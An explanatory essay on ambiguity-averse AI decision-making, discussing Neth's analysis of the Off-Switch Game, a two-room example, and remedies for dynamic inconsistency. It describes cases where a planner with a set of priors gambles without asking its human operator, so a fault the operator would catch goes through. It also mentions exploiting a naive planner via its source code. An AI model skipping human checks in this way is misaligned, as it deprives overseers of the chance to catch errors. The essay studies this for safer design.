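Many safety proposals rely on an AI system checking with a person before it acts. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines a model of this called the Off-Switch Game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. In one example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Its goal is to maximize her utility, but it is uncertain how much she would like the hotel, and treats any utility from −40 to 60 as equally likely. Booking without asking gives her an average utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, with an average utility of 30, and otherwise she gets zero, so asking gives her an average of 18.

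Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking the human is never worse for an agent that maximises expected utility, provided the human decides rationally. They compare this to the theorem that free information never makes such an agent worse off. Neth credits that theorem to the statistician I. J. Good and points out that it does not cover agents with sets of priors, which may avoid information. A designer who builds an agent with a set of priors therefore cannot count on it to defer to the human.

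This objection does not apply to the basic game, however, because Alice makes the final choice. Asking gives her the utility of the hotel if that is positive and zero otherwise. Whatever Alice wants, this is at least as good as booking or doing nothing, so a maxmin agent has no reason to avoid asking. Problems arise if the human only supplies information and the agent makes the decision.

For example, suppose the agent in the two-room case can't see which room it is in but can ask an operator. In either room, there is a 5% chance of a fault that makes the gamble yield −1. If the agent asks, the operator reports both the room and any fault.

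| Behaviour | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Gamble without asking | 0.425 |
| Ask, then gamble unless there is a fault | 0.495 |
| Ask, then play safe whatever the answer | 0.4 |

The best plan is to ask and then gamble unless there is a fault, but an agent that updates prior by prior will play safe as soon as it hears which room it is in. A sophisticated planner foresees this and gambles without asking, because gambling is worth 0.425 and asking and then playing safe is worth only 0.4. One time in twenty, it runs into a fault that the operator would have caught. A naive planner asks because it expects to follow the best plan, but then it plays safe. In this case the naive planner is the safer of the two. An agent that updates according to its plan asks and then gambles unless there is a fault, as the designer would want.

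This is the clearest case in which inconsistency defeats the purpose of a cautious design, though the result depends on the details. If the operator could report faults without naming the room, the sophisticated planner would ask, because nothing it heard would lead it to abandon the best plan. The designer could also make the check compulsory. If the fault caused a loss of more than 1.5, the agent would no longer gamble without asking, because playing safe would have the better worst case. That last protection works only for dangers that the agent's models include and do not underestimate, and people often want a human check precisely to catch the other dangers.

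Pessimism can also make an agent ask more often. Neth considers a version of the hotel example in which Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer. If Rob is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser and thinks her utility lies between −10 and 90, it does better to book without asking if she is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. If Rob instead applies the maxmin rule and is unsure whether the right range is this one or the original −40 to 60, booking without asking has a worst case of only 10, and Rob keeps asking unless Alice is wrong more than about 31% of the time. Similarly, Cohen and Hutter's agent becomes more likely to call on its mentor after it reverses its plan in the two rooms.

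### The remedies compared

A designer can leave the inconsistency in place or remove it in one of three ways. The values in the table are worst cases over the original set of priors.

| | Two-room result | Dynamically consistent? | Consequentialist? | Computation | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the inconsistency | Plans to gamble, then plays safe: 0.4 | No | Yes | Harder if the agent foresees its reversals, because it must track its later choices | 0.1 under every prior; sometimes the willingness to ask |
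| Use the rectangular hull | Plays safe as planned: 0.4 | Yes, for the expected information structure | Yes | One step at a time | Hedges between branches; some known odds become ambiguous |
| Update by the plan | Gambles as planned: 0.5 | Yes | No | The agent must first search over whole plans | A belief state that depends only on the evidence |
| Use one pessimistic prior | Depends on the prior: 0.5 if $t = 0.5$, 0.3 if $t = 0.2$ | Yes | Yes | One step at a time, though exact updating can be intractable | Ellsberg's preferences; protection if the prior is wrong |

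A single pessimistic prior is hard to choose because both rooms share one $t$, so a value that is pessimistic about room A is optimistic about room B. An agent that is certain $t$ is 0.2 plays safe in A and gambles in B, which is worth only 0.3 if $t$ is really 0.8. To be pessimistic about both rooms, the agent needs a prior from outside the original set, and it then plays safe in both, as it would with the hull.

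Updating by the plan gives the best result in the two rooms, but Elga (2010) objects to two versions of it. In one, an agent's actions narrow its beliefs, so after refusing bet A it thinks rain is at least 60% likely and is willing to take bet B. Elga objects that such an agent would become confident of rain by putting on a raincoat. If the agent were an AI system, an overseer who inspected its working beliefs would see the effects of its plans mixed with its evidence. Separating the models the system considers possible from the set it uses to choose, as Epstein and Schneider do, would avoid this confusion.

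In the other version, the agent's beliefs stay the same but it sticks to its plans. Elga asks why an agent that cares only about money should take bet B just because it refused bet A earlier, when bet B's consequences are the same either way. This is a hard question for a person, who can always reconsider, but a designer can point to the better result that a resolute system gets in the two rooms.

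### When some inconsistency is tolerable

Successful organisations are often inconsistent. Bales points out that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no director has them, and that democracies change direction when governments change. Both face strong competition and survive, so either the inconsistency does them little harm or they gain something that makes up for it. Bales offers this only as a suggestive comparison, and none of these organisations was designed to prevent a catastrophe.

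Perfect consistency may also be unachievable. Neth notes that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard even in fairly simple models, so an agent with a single prior will have to approximate it. An agent that assigns any positive probability to updating incorrectly can sometimes be right to refuse free information. Replacing a set of priors with a single prior therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

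Consistency is also weak evidence of how well an agent performs. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out that coherence results only rule out certain combinations of decisions. They describe simulations of 1,000 successive games in which players could bet on a coin of unknown bias or abstain, after seeing four more tosses before each game. A Bayesian player that began by treating every bias as equally likely did better than the tested players that used sets of priors. This counts against using sets of priors for ordinary betting, but the simulated players could not suffer a catastrophe, so the result does not show whether worst-case planning is worthwhile when a catastrophe is possible.

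The case for tolerating inconsistency is strongest for a limited system that does short tasks, can't modify itself, doesn't trade with strangers and can't decline the information its operators provide. Such a system can still reverse its plans, but it has few ways to respond that would make it less safe. Cohen's *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes an agent hampered by too much pessimism as a graceful failure rather than a catastrophic one, and playing safe in both rooms fits that description. Other reversals may not fit it, because an agent can become less cautious than it planned when a bad model drops out of its set, or stop halfway through a job it would have done better not to start.

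For foreseeable problems, a designer can estimate how much inconsistency loses by taking the worst-case value of the agent's best plan and subtracting the worst-case value of what the agent will actually do. In the two rooms the difference is 0.1, which may be acceptable if the same caution prevents a much larger loss elsewhere. The estimate is less reliable if outsiders can inspect the system. Bales notes that access to an AI's source code might make some kinds of exploitation more likely, and someone with a copy of a naive planner could search for trades like the ones that took nearly 0.3 of its 0.4.
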